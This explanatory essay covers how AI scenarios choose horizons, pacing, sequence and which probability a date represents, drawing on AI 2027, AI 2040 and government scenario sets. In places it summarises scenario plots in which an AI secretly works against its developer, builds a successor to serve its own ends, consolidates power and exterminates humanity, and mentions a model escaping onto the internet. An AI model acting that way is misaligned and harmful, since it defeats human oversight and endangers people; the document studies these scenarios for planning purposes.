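# Time horizons, pacing and the order of events in AI scenarios

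## What an AI scenario is and the three timing choices it makes

An AI scenario is a concrete account of one way advanced artificial intelligence could develop, usually with dates. Researchers, think tanks and government offices write them to work out what very capable AI might lead to, and to give policymakers something specific to plan for. A typical scenario follows a handful of companies and governments, often under invented names, and describes what their AI systems can do at each stage and how others react. The best known is *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit. In one of its two endings, AI systems kill nearly all of humanity in 2030.

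A probability forecast, unlike a scenario, assigns a number to a single event defined in advance. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, cite a large expert survey whose answers amount to a 50% chance that machines will outperform people at every task by 2047. A scenario combines many events and seldom includes a probability for the whole sequence, which would be small. If each of ten events is 80% likely once all the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, even if the dates don't have to be right. Adding detail makes a scenario easier to picture but reduces the chance that all of it will happen.

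Detail is nevertheless the purpose of a scenario. In a text that language models drafted and human researchers checked, Sarma and colleagues observe that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given policy would change that chance. A scenario writer has to decide what leads to what, so a reader can look for the link that a policy might break. The RAND report recommends using forecasts to structure scenarios and preparing for those that are plausible and would matter, as defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. Kokotajlo and colleagues claim that writing out the whole picture also helped them notice questions and connections they had missed. This is testimony from scenario writers, and it doesn't show whether readers make better decisions.

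### Predictive, exploratory and prescriptive scenarios

Authors write scenarios for different purposes, and the purpose determines what counts as a mistake. *AI 2027* is predictive. Its authors say they aimed for accuracy and were not recommending anything. They chose 2027 because it was then their single most likely year for superhuman AI, and they have since graded the story against events. The two endings make different claims. They first wrote the "race" ending, which seemed most plausible to them. They then returned to the branching point and wrote a "slowdown" ending by asking what would most likely leave humans in control. The slowdown ending is a guess at how a good outcome might come about, which is a much weaker claim than predicting that it will.

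The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, wrote *The future of AI* as an exploratory set, meaning one that presents contrasting futures so that policymakers can test their plans against each. Its five scenarios differ mainly in whether automated research advances AI quickly or progress levels off, and in whether one actor dominates or many compete. Each scenario has two endings. In the slowest, "Plateau", the leading company gambles on one enormous training run in 2027. In one ending, the run disappoints and a fairly comfortable "AI winter" follows. In the other, the run succeeds, a rival publishes a similar model, and hackers strip out the safeguards.

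CFG considered giving its five futures likelihoods and decided against it. Readers cannot assume that each has a one-in-five chance, because the team chose the futures partly for their usefulness. For example, it left out worlds in which anybody can download a powerful model and no large-scale misuse follows, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policy. The same caution applies to the British government's set, GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, which combines six critical uncertainties in different ways to produce five narratives.

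A prescriptive scenario describes what its authors think people should do. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", is "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026), which reported the release on 9 July, described the group as believing that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it until the world is ready. Because *AI 2040* is a recommendation, the arrival of superintelligence in 2032 would not make the year in its title a failed forecast. A plan fails if the people in it would never do what it requires. One reader raised this kind of objection in a comment under AI Futures Project's announcement, arguing that the plan requires political leaders to have adopted the AI safety community's view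 of the world by 2028, and that it leaves out the possibility that Washington simply takes over the AI companies.

### Horizon, pacing and sequence

An author who puts dates on a scenario has to choose its horizon, pacing and sequence. The scenario horizon is the date or event at which the story stops. Pacing is how much calendar time passes between one event and the next, including the wait from publication to the first event. Sequence is the order in which the events occur, whatever their dates. The events worth dating are milestones, which are defined levels of AI capability or other defined events whose arrival someone can check.

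An author can get any one of these choices wrong and the other two right. Suppose a scenario has four events at six-month intervals and stops at the fourth because its author believes people will make no important decisions after that. The table compares this scenario with three ways the world might depart from it.

| Event | Scenario | World where the horizon is wrong | World where the pacing is wrong | World where the sequence is wrong |
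|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes nearly all of a leading company's code | Jan 2028 | Jan 2028 | Jan 2028 | Jan 2028 |
| Spies steal the company's best model | Jul 2028 | Jul 2028 | Jan 2029 | Jan 2029 |
| The government starts to license large training runs | Jan 2029 | Jan 2029 | Jan 2030 | Jul 2028 |
| AI runs the company's research without people | Jul 2029 | Jul 2029 | Jan 2031 | Jul 2029 |
| The government shuts the company's data centres | absent | Jan 2030 | absent | absent |

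If the horizon is wrong, all four events happen on time, but the story ends six months before the most important decision, and readers conclude that human choice ended in July 2029. If the pacing is wrong, events happen in the depicted order and reach the same end point, but they take 36 months instead of the scenario's 18. The pace ratio, the speed of real progress divided by the speed the scenario depicted, is then 18/36, or 0.5. A ratio of 1 would mean events were on schedule.

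The sequence error may do the most damage, although it looks the mildest because it only swaps two events and leaves the gaps intact. If licensing comes before the theft, the licence can require security good enough to keep the spies out, and then any part of the scenario that depends on the theft no longer follows.

The errors can be separated this neatly only because the toy scenario ends at an event rather than on a fixed date. If its horizon had been 31 December 2029, the slower pace would have pushed two of the four events beyond it.

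Some scenarios involve only one of these choices. Scenario planners distinguish end-state scenarios, which describe the world in some future year, from scenarios that describe the path leading there. An end-state scenario has a horizon, which is the year it describes, but no pacing or sequence, because it covers a single point in time.

CFG moved from one kind to the other as it worked. The team began with nine yes-or-no parameters. One was whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold, and another was whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, have a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models. Nine parameters allow 2⁹, or 512, combinations, each an unordered list of facts about a world. The team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and sorted the rest into about ten groups. It then drafted each one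 year by year, and at that stage it had to decide what came first and how long everything took.

### From war planning to *What 2026 looks like*

Scenario writing began as a planning method in the decades after the Second World War. At RAND in the 1950s, the strategist Herman Kahn wrote out hypothetical courses of a nuclear war so that officials could think through decisions for which they had no precedent. Companies took up the method later. The oil company Shell, where Pierre Wack led the work, used it in the early 1970s to prepare managers for a sharp rise in the oil price, which came in 1973. Work on AI scenarios draws on both traditions. CFG names as models a RAND study of emerging technology, Shell's 2025 energy scenarios and the socio-economic pathways of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It also names a different kind of model, a single detailed timeline about AI alone.

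That timeline, *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), appeared on 6 August 2021. In it, Kokotajlo complained that writers mostly work backwards from an ending they have already chosen, and that even the researcher Paul Christiano's useful AI-disaster stories gave no dates or durations. Without those, readers can follow the order of events but can't check the pacing. Kokotajlo worked forwards, writing a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that built on it, and so on. He expected the real world to diverge quickly, and claimed only that he knew of no equally detailed account that was clearly more plausible. He meant to carry on to "singularity/extinction/utopia" but stopped at 2026. In a later comment under the post, he explained that AI took over in his unfinished draft of 2027, and that he had found takeover difficult and confusing to write about. By 2025, an introduction that Manuel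 reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum described this as having "chickened out". Kokotajlo suspected that the early stop had let many readers who thought transformative AI was 20 years off accept the story without noticing that the AI abilities he described for 2026 pointed to a takeover soon after.

### The plot of *AI 2027* and the terms it uses

Kokotajlo later wrote a new scenario with four co-authors. They too wrote one period after another until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises (role-played run-throughs of the future) and comments from more than 100 people. They consider the 2021 story surprisingly successful and say it predicted sweeping chip export controls and $100 million training runs. Its dates were less accurate. It had AI matching human experts at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, and Kokotajlo later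 acknowledged that this had happened sooner than he expected. Alexander, the blogger who wrote much of the new scenario's prose, warned in *Introducing AI 2027* that the team did not expect to be as lucky again.

In *AI 2027*, AI agents are impressive but unreliable in mid-2025. OpenBrain, an invented American company, builds Agent-1 to help with AI research, and by early 2026 its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI. China centralises its own AI research in mid-2026 and steals OpenBrain's Agent-2 in February 2027. Agent-3, a superhuman coder, follows in March, and by September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research and secretly works against the company. In October a whistleblower leaks the evidence, and a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In the race ending, the committee votes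 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's ends, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, the American and Chinese AIs strike a deal in 2029, and their joint successor exterminates humanity in mid-2030. In the slowdown ending, the committee chooses differently and humans stay in control.

The middle of this story has four capability milestones. A superhuman coder (March 2027) can do the job of the best human coder in AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. A superhuman AI researcher, or SAR (August 2027), meets that standard for all cognitive work in AI research; roughly, a company would by then prefer AIs working alone to the best human researchers working without AI. A superintelligent AI researcher follows in November and superintelligence in December, so the intervals shrink from five months to three to one.

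The automated coder (AC) is a milestone similar to the superhuman coder. It is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. Takeoff is the period from the automation of AI research, or of the coding it involves, to superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, takeoff lasts nine months, starting from the superhuman coder.

The shrinking intervals depend on the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI progress runs because AI systems help with the research. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company achieves in one week what would otherwise take a week and a half. Kokotajlo and colleagues apply the multiplier only to progress in algorithms. They estimate that about half of ordinary progress comes from growth in computing power, which does not speed up, so when OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 10 in June 2027, overall progress runs only about five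 times as fast. The multiplier compares research with AI to research without it at the same moment, so a high multiplier can accompany modest gains if discoveries are becoming harder to find.

"Time horizon" has two meanings in this field. People who discuss scenarios often mean the scenario horizon. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, means the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate of either 50% or 80%. The unambiguous name for this is the METR task horizon. *AI 2027* uses both. Its race ending has a scenario horizon of 2030, with a glimpse of 2035. Its explanation for expecting a superhuman coder so early assumes that such a system would need a METR task horizon of a little over one year at 80% success. That year is the time a skilled person would spend on the task, not the time the system would take or the date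 it would arrive.

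## How far ahead a scenario runs

### Ending at a date or at an event

A scenario can end on a fixed date, such as 31 December 2030, or at an event, such as the arrival of superintelligence. Despite the year in its title, *AI 2027* ends when humanity's fate is settled.

If a scenario ends on a fixed date, slower progress can push events past the end, as in the toy scenario. A scenario that ends at an event keeps them all. But a fixed date lets readers compare several scenarios at the same moment and know when they can check the result.

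Choosing an event as the endpoint also commits the author to a claim about what matters. Someone who believes that human decisions will count for little after superintelligence would naturally end a scenario there. A reader who expects governments and courts to keep constraining AI will think that scenario ends too early.

Some scenarios have no suitable event to end on. In CFG's "Plateau", neither ending builds to a climax, and both stop in 2029. The fast "Take-off" scenario runs longer, and CFG's published estimates for one of its endings continue to 2032, so readers can't compare that ending with "Plateau" after 2029.

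### Decisions, and the shelf life of forecasts

A scenario can test a decision only if it runs until the decision has had some effect. The earliest useful horizon is the date of the decision plus the time needed to carry it out and see results. Suppose a government decides in 2027 to license large training runs, needs two years to set up a licensing body, and expects to learn within another year whether companies comply. Its scenario has to reach 2030. If the same government is deciding how many teachers to train, and AI may change what teachers do, its scenario has to run well into the 2030s.

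Forecasts become less useful the further ahead they look, and AI forecasts have dated quickly. Sarma and colleagues report that on Metaculus, a forecasting website, the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work) moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. A scenario ending in 2050 would have stopped about 20 years before AGI by the 2020 forecast, but about 17 years after it by the 2026 forecast. Prediction markets don't help much at this range. Few people take part because they would have to tie up their money for decades, and a rich participant can easily move the price.

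Experts find it hard to predict AI progress even a few years ahead. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, reports that the specialists consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict the rate of progress by 2030. *AI 2027* mostly extends existing trends up to the end of 2026 and describes its forecasts as substantially more uncertain after that, as AI begins to speed up AI research.

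A scenario's starting point also goes out of date. Hobbs and colleagues published in February 2026, using information available up to October 2025. Sarma and colleagues report that METR's December 2025 evaluation of a leading model gave a task horizon of nearly five hours at 50% success. By February 2026 the figure was about 12 hours, according to GO-Science, the British Government Office for Science. GO-Science warns that this figure covers software tasks and doesn't carry over to work in general.

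This may partly explain why the two official sets of scenarios differ on the slowest plausible future. In the OECD scenario "Progress Stalls", AI in 2030 is about as capable as it was in late 2025. The GO-Science scenarios, published four months after the OECD's, include no such plateau. Even at their lowest capability score, systems in 2030 are "substantially more capable than those available today".

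### The slowest process in the story

A scenario has to run as long as the slowest process it is meant to show. Research inside an AI company can change within months, while factories, schools and labour markets usually take much longer.

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasters often treat as one. A capability exists once an AI system has it, probably first inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when people use that capability widely in products or at work. Societal transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, security or international politics become measurable. Computer scientists mostly forecast capability, while economists mostly forecast economic effects. A researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. A scenario that ends in 2030 can cover the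 researcher's forecast but would have to run another 15 years to cover the economist's.

The best historical evidence for such a long gap comes from electricity. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across whole sectors arrived two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the same delay for AI, since companies can distribute software almost instantly, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment. The ChatGPT figure shows that people can start using AI very quickly, but it gives little evidence of how soon their use changes what an economy produces.

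The RAND review also cites a much larger gap, between the 2047 estimate for machines that outperform people at every task and the same expert survey's median date of 2116 for the "full automation of labor". In their summary, Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, but in their methods chapter they attribute the gap to how the survey framed the question. The second explanation is safer, because respondents were told to consider whether machines could feasibly do every occupation and to ignore whether anyone would adopt them. The 69-year gap shows how sensitive experts are to wording, and is no guide to how long deployment takes or how far ahead a scenario should run.

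How far ahead a scenario should run depends on who will use it. Sarma and colleagues advise that security measures should follow developments in capability, since a dangerous system can do harm before it is widely used. Policies on jobs and education can follow observed economic effects, which appear later and leave more time to react. A security ministry might learn most from a scenario that covers three years in detail, while an education ministry needs a longer one and has to accept that the later years are mostly guesswork.

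### What the commissioning body can use

Official scenarios usually have to serve many readers, and a shared date makes that easier. GO-Science wants all British departments to use its set as a common baseline and build more specific scenarios on it for their own policies. If the transport and health departments tested their plans against different years, they would struggle to combine the results.

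The timetable for writing scenarios also matters. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the first edition of the set, had to be ready in time to inform the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. The team worked quickly and warned that parts of the scenarios might soon be out of date. They were not published until April 2025.

The 2026 edition kept 2030 as its target year. The end of 2030 was about seven years away when the team wrote the first edition, less than six when it was published, and four and a half when the second edition appeared in June 2026. If GO-Science had kept the original seven-year horizon, the new scenarios would describe 2033. Keeping 2030 let officials compare the two editions directly, but left less time for a policy to take effect. GO-Science partly made up for this by adding a short outlook to 2040 to each scenario, with a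 warning that outcomes become much more uncertain over that period.

Some bodies face the opposite problem, because their subject changes faster than they publish. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review that governments commissioned, came out in January 2025 and was meant to be annual. Sarma and colleagues recount that it needed updates in October and November because AI capabilities had advanced. For such bodies, the length of a scenario's steps matters more than its horizon, since yearly steps give little guidance to someone who has to revise an assessment after ten months.

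### The horizons of existing exercises

The table shows when seven exercises end and how they divide the time before that. One is a survey question from the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting and runs a panel of AI experts. The institute gives the experts three short descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, for slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asks what share of the panel will choose each as the best match at that time.

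| Exercise | Where it stops | Length of each step | Grounds the authors give |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | At an event: humanity's fate, which the race ending places in 2030 | About four months in 2025 and 2026, one month in most of 2027, a year after that | They wrote until the story reached an ending |
| *AI 2040* | At an event: superintelligence, in 2040 | A planned delay of ten years takes up most of the story | Superintelligence should wait until the world is ready |
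| CFG, five scenarios | Varies: 2029 in both "Plateau" endings, 2032 in "Loss of Control" | Drafted year by year; published steps in "Plateau" run from a few months to almost two years | Changes from one year to the next can alter the strategic situation |
| Government Office for Science, first edition | On a date: 2030 | No regular steps; each narrative covers the events leading up to 2030 | Each end state had to seem possible by 2030 |
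| GO-Science, 2026 edition | On a date: 2030, with a short outlook to 2040 | None; it describes 2030 and dates a few earlier events | Outcomes stay relevant for longer than details of individual models |
| Hobbs and colleagues, for the OECD | On a date: 2030 | None; it describes 2030 | Governments need a baseline for policy |
| Forecasting Research Institute | On a date: the end of 2030 | None | The panel itself judges the match when the date arrives |

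For the sets that stop in 2030, the reasons in the last column explain what the authors chose to describe, but not why they chose 2030 over 2032. One plausible reason is that the available evidence goes no further. The research organisation Epoch AI has estimated how large a training run could be by 2030, given limits on power, chips and data, and both CFG and Hobbs and colleagues draw on estimates of this kind. The authors may also have chosen 2030 because it is a round number.

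Because so many sets of scenarios end in 2030, readers can compare them. Hobbs and colleagues write that if progress stalls, AI in 2030 can do tasks that take people hours. If progress slows, it can do tasks that take hours or days, and if progress continues, tasks that take about a month. GO-Science uses similar categories, so an official can check whether one set includes a future that the other leaves out. The disadvantage is that an official who reads all these sets will still learn very little about the years after 2030.

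### What a fixed date hides

Two scenarios can match at the cut-off and diverge soon afterwards. The "Take-off" scenario has two endings, "The Cognitive Revolution" and "Loss of Control". CFG tracks each ending by the computing power used in the year's largest training run and by a score on RE-Bench, a METR test of how well AI systems do AI research. The RE-Bench scores are identical in the two endings from 2029 onwards. Computing power follows its ordinary trend in both until 2031, when the AI systems in "Loss of Control" start to expand it faster to consolidate their own power. At the end of 2030, the two endings are therefore the same on both measures. The stories may well differ by then in ways that neither measure covers, which is a good reason for a scenario with a fixed date to report more than capability.

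Two of the GO-Science scenarios, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", form a similar pair. They have the same capability score for 2030, and GO-Science describes their AI systems' abilities in almost the same words, but progress was held back for different reasons. In "Slow Burn", it slowed after 2028 because developers ran short of computing power and good data and reached the limits of existing designs. In "Open Frontier", a geopolitical conflict disrupted the supply of chips. If the conflict ended in 2031 and supply recovered, progress in "Open Frontier" could pick up within a year or two, whereas in "Slow Burn" it would probably have to wait for a new kind of AI design. A policymaker who saw only the capability score would have no reason to plan differently for the two scenarios after 2030.

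Small differences in growth also take time to become visible. CFG assumes that the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in "Plateau" and 3.5-fold a year in "Take-off". If those rates held, the "Take-off" run would be 1.4 times as large as the "Plateau" run after one year (3.5 ÷ 2.5) and about 5.4 times as large after five (1.4⁵). The gap in CFG's estimates is wider, because growth slows more sharply in "Plateau". CFG also used the same text for several scenarios until a distinctive event separated them, and its research-automation estimates for "Arms Race" and "Diplomacy" do not diverge until 2027. If those two scenarios had stopped at the end of 2026, they would have looked much the same.

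A fixed end date also excludes any milestone that the author expects shortly after it. In GO-Science's "Take-Off", leading AI systems outperform human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029 onwards. If that means January 2029, the milestone comes about 30.5 months after the scenario's publication, and the horizon, the end of 2030, comes after about 54.5 months. The milestone stays inside the horizon only if real progress runs at more than about 56% of the depicted speed. At half the depicted speed, it would arrive in July 2031. GO-Science sorts its futures by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030, so a world seven months from that milestone might count as one in which progress had only "continued".

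The omission matters because preparation has to begin before the event. If a government needs three years to prepare for a milestone in July 2031, it has to start in July 2028, well within the period the scenario covers. Officials who read a description of 2030 as a finished state would see no reason to start preparing.

Authors can partly make up for a scenario's cut-off by describing where things are heading at that point. In its outlook for "Slow Burn", GO-Science warns that a slow decade could make a later breakthrough more of a surprise, although organisations may also have had more time to prepare. It also raises the possibility that China overtakes the United States. GO-Science's outlooks are brief and don't date particular milestones, so readers learn what might come after 2030 but not how soon. Authors could also list the milestones they expect in the two or three years after the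 cut-off, without extending the story to cover them.

### Scenarios for several timeframes

An organisation needs more than one horizon to suit all its decisions. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) recommended that companies trying to build AGI write scenarios for different timeframes, from the next few months to several years, and others for emergencies. They took the method from risk management in other industries and suggested scenarios about AI progress, the market for AGI and geopolitics.

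The timeframes suit different decisions. A company about to train or release a model needs to know what could happen in the coming months, while one planning data centres or safety research that will take years to produce results has to look further ahead. Writing both a short and a long scenario also exposes contradictions between them. If the short scenario ends with a competitor releasing a model that anyone can download, the long one can't assume that a few companies control the technology from the following month.

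Emergency scenarios don't need a calendar date. Koessler and Schuett give the examples of a leaked model, a model that "escapes" onto the internet, and a test that reveals a model to be highly aware of its own situation. The timeline starts with the incident, whether that is next month or in 2029. A company might plan the first 48 hours after a leak in detail and keep the plan for years, as long as it updates the plan's assumptions about what the leaked model can do. A wrong forecast of when AGI will arrive does much less harm to such a plan.

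Koessler and Schuett acknowledge that there is little evidence that scenarios written this way come true, and they advise against treating them as predictions. They suggest using them for monitoring, so that a company takes it as a warning if events keep happening as a dangerous scenario implied. This works only if the scenario includes observable events before its horizon, because a company can't compare what happens in 2028 with a scenario that describes only 2030.

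## Which probability a scenario's date stands for

Anyone who compares events with a scenario also needs to know what its author meant by a date. "2027" could be the year in which the author thinks the event is most likely to happen, or the year by which it is as likely as not to have happened. A forecaster can consistently put those two dates years apart.

### Mode, median and mean

A forecaster who is unsure when a milestone will arrive can spread probability over the possible dates. The modal year is the year that gets the most probability. The median is the date by which arrival is 50% likely. The mean is the average of the possible dates, weighted by probability. AI forecasters seldom use the mean, because it is not finite if there is even a small chance that the milestone never arrives.

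The three coincide on a symmetrical bell curve. AI forecasts are usually lopsided, because a milestone that hasn't arrived yet can't come earlier than today but could come very late. An older Epoch AI review of transformative AI forecasts (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did) lists a Metaculus forecast with a 10% chance by 2025, 50% by 2039 and 90% only by 2193. The 10% date is 14 years before the median, and the 90% date is 154 years after it.

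People who expect AGI soon also give some probability to much later dates. In *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, puts a 25% chance on AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. By AGI he means AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He thinks it could come early if AI speeds up its own development, and late if computing power runs short around 2028 or current systems have a hidden weakness. He leaves the remaining 25% mostly for the possibility that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything". His figures average 3.6% a year between 2027 and 2034 and 2.3% a year from then to 2045, while the few years up to 2027 total 25%. His most likely year is therefore probably well before his median.

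The lognormal distribution, a common model for waiting times, shows how far apart the three dates can be. Suppose that in April 2025 a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within four years, which makes the median wait four years. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, so the wait is as likely to be less than half the median as more than double it. The parameter σ (sigma) sets the spread. If σ is 0.8, the wait has about a two-in-three chance of being between 1.8 and 8.9 years.

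The forecaster then gives a 31% chance to a wait of two to four years and the same chance to a wait of four to eight. The earlier period is half as long, so a year in it gets about twice as much probability on average. Very short waits are unlikely, however, and the probability per year peaks where these two effects balance, at the median multiplied by exp(−σ²). The mean is the median multiplied by exp(σ²/2), because the small chance of a very long wait raises the average.

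| | Wait from April 2025 | Date | Chance of arrival by that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 4 × exp(−0.64) ≈ 2.1 years | Mid-2027 | 21% |
| Median | 4 years | April 2029 | 50% |
| Mean | 4 × exp(0.32) ≈ 5.5 years | Late 2030 | 66% |

This forecaster thinks AGI is more likely to arrive in 2027 than in any other single year, but gives 2027 only about a 17% chance. The chance is about 15% for 2028, 13% for 2026 and 12% for 2029. There is about a 32% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2027, so the forecaster can call 2027 the most likely year and still put the odds at two to one that it will end without AGI. The years after 2030 together have a 33% chance, almost twice that of 2027, although each has a smaller chance than 2027.

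For a given median, the modal year also gets earlier as the forecaster becomes less certain. With the same four-year median, the mode is in the second half of 2028 if σ is 0.4 and in March 2026 if σ is 1.2. An early modal year can therefore be a sign of great uncertainty, although most readers would take it as a sign of confidence.

### How *AI 2027* got its year

In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of an AI safety research podcast, co-author Eli Lifland recalls that the year in the title was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at most things except "long-horizon agency", the ability to carry out tasks with many steps over a long period, and that training would mainly need to improve that ability.

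By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved later than 2027. Lifland says that the team members all saw 2027 as one of the most likely years for takeoff, or close to it. In a note added to *AI 2027* on 22 November 2025, the authors made the slightly stronger claim that 2027 was their modal year and that their medians were "somewhat longer". The chance that AGI arrives by 2027 is about 50% if that year is a median, but may be much lower if it is a mode, as in the lognormal example.

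The team didn't move the story to match the new medians. Lifland tells AXRP that they finished forecasting the milestone dates fairly late, and that shifting the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. The forecasts did influence the gaps between milestones, such as the time from automated coding to superintelligence. The team could more easily change the figures for computing power after writing the plot.

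*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a January 2026 blog post from the AI Futures Project, gives a history of both men's median forecasts for the arrival of AGI, which they define as AI that matches top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, as the first draft began | 2027 | 2038 |
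| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

When Lifland began the first draft, his median was 11 years later than the year in the story. The gap was much smaller by publication, but he still thought AGI was more likely than not to arrive after 2030. The two versions of the team's forecasting model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder. Lifland put his own at 2030 because the model might be flawed or leave something out, then added a year for AGI. "The authors' forecast" could therefore have meant a mode, either man's median or the output of either version of the model.

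A date also can't stand for a probability until the author has said which milestone it refers to. Lifland, speaking from memory more than a year after publication, wasn't sure whether Kokotajlo's 2027 median had been for AGI or superintelligence, and thought his median for superintelligence might have been 2030. In the story, superintelligence arrives in December 2027.

A writer who uses the most likely outcome for everything, including the date, will also produce a story far calmer than they expect the world to be. Lifland gives the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month. The event is unlikely in any one month, so the writer would always leave it out, yet the chance that it happens at least once in three years is about two in three (1 − 0.97³⁶). Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably had too few such surprises, although each one would have been easy for critics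 to attack.

### The 2026 clarification and the press

In December 2025 AI Futures Project finished a new forecasting model, and newspapers reported that its forecasters had postponed their prediction. The January post corrected those reports. Its main table compares the April 2025 forecasts with the new ones and separates the forecasters' overall judgements from their models' results. It uses three measures: the modal year, the median arrival date and the "arrival date with median parameters".

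The last of these is the date a model gives if every uncertain input is set to its median. It can differ considerably from the median arrival date, which is the date by which half the runs have reached the milestone when the model is run many times with randomly drawn inputs. For example, suppose AGI needs two breakthroughs, one after the other, and each is equally likely to take one, two or five years. Each has a median of two years, so a model with median inputs gives four years. But the nine equally likely combinations add up to 2, 3, 3, 4, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 10 years, and the median of those is six. Five of the nine include at least one five-year delay, which is enough to bring the total to six years or more, and a model with median inputs leaves those delays out.

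AI Futures Project says that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the old modal year with the new model's date for median parameters. The Washington Post also compared the old modal year with Kokotajlo's new medians. Such a comparison can show a delay even when nobody has changed their mind. If the forecaster in the lognormal example gave the mode one day and the median the next, their forecast for AGI would appear to have moved almost two years later.

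Kokotajlo did change his mind, but by less than comparing the old mode with his new median suggests. The gap between the old mode of 2027 and his January 2026 median of December 2030 is about three and a half years, if a year given without a month means the middle of that year, as it does in the authors' graph. His medians had moved by about two and a half years.

A median also moves later on its own as time passes without the milestone arriving, because the early dates are ruled out. In the lognormal example, this adds less than a month to the median by January 2026 and about eight months by the end of that year. If Kokotajlo's distribution resembled the example, almost all of his shift up to January came from a change of view.

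The same four newspapers mistook Lifland's forecast for Kokotajlo's. They reported the default results on the new model's website, which were based on Lifland's median inputs. The website named Lifland as the source of those inputs. His median for AGI was about four years later than Kokotajlo's, so the mix-up may have made the apparent delay much longer. The team has since changed the default to Kokotajlo's inputs.

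AI Futures Project also complains that the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Inc's headline said that Kokotajlo had predicted AI "would end humanity in 2027". In the story, humanity goes extinct in mid-2030, and only in one of the two endings.

The authors bear some responsibility for the confusion. They mentioned their uncertainty several times in the scenario, but they put a year in its title and did not add the note about modes and medians until almost eight months after publication. They call the comparison of a mode with a median "wrong, but tricky", and acknowledge that they hadn't given the old medians or the new modes much prominence, so a journalist who wanted to compare two modes or two medians would have had to look for the figures.

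The forecasts soon moved in the other direction. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. The change came partly from new METR measurements and partly from Kokotajlo lowering his estimate of the abilities an automated coder would need. A November update shortened the team's timelines again. A scenario takes months to write, so its dates can't stay at a median that moves this quickly.

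### How *AI 2040* took 2030

In *AI 2040*, the year that stands for a probability is the default, 2030, rather than the 2040 in the title. On the scenario's website, under "AI timelines?", AI Futures Project explains that the authors don't know how much time remains, but that a concrete scenario needs a concrete timeline. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a column for the Japanese company Timewell, describes how they chose 2030. When Thomas Larsen, the lead author, started the project, he thought it about as likely as not that AI research would be fully automated by 2030 if nobody intervened. Kokotajlo had thought the same about 2027 when work on the earlier scenario began. The team wanted its scenarios to cover different parts of the range of timelines it considered possible.

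The 2027 and 2030 dates are therefore two people's medians, formed at different times, and the gap between them is not a three-year revision of one forecast. According to Hamamoto, Kokotajlo expects events to move somewhat faster than *AI 2040* depicts. The two scenarios also leave out much of the range of possible dates. The forecaster in the lognormal example puts a third of the probability after 2030, but neither scenario shows what happens if automating AI research would take until 2035 even with no one slowing it down.

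The choice of default year also affected which policies the authors could include. In *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments reach their agreement in 2029, a year before AI research would otherwise be fully automated. If the authors had kept 2027 as the default, the agreement would have had to come in 2026, the year they published the scenario, and would have been much harder to make believable.

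### Depicting an early date or the median

The best argument for using a date earlier than the median is that preparation takes time. A government that finishes preparing on the median date has a 50% chance of being too late. In the lognormal example, finishing on the modal date, in mid-2027, reduces that chance to 21%.

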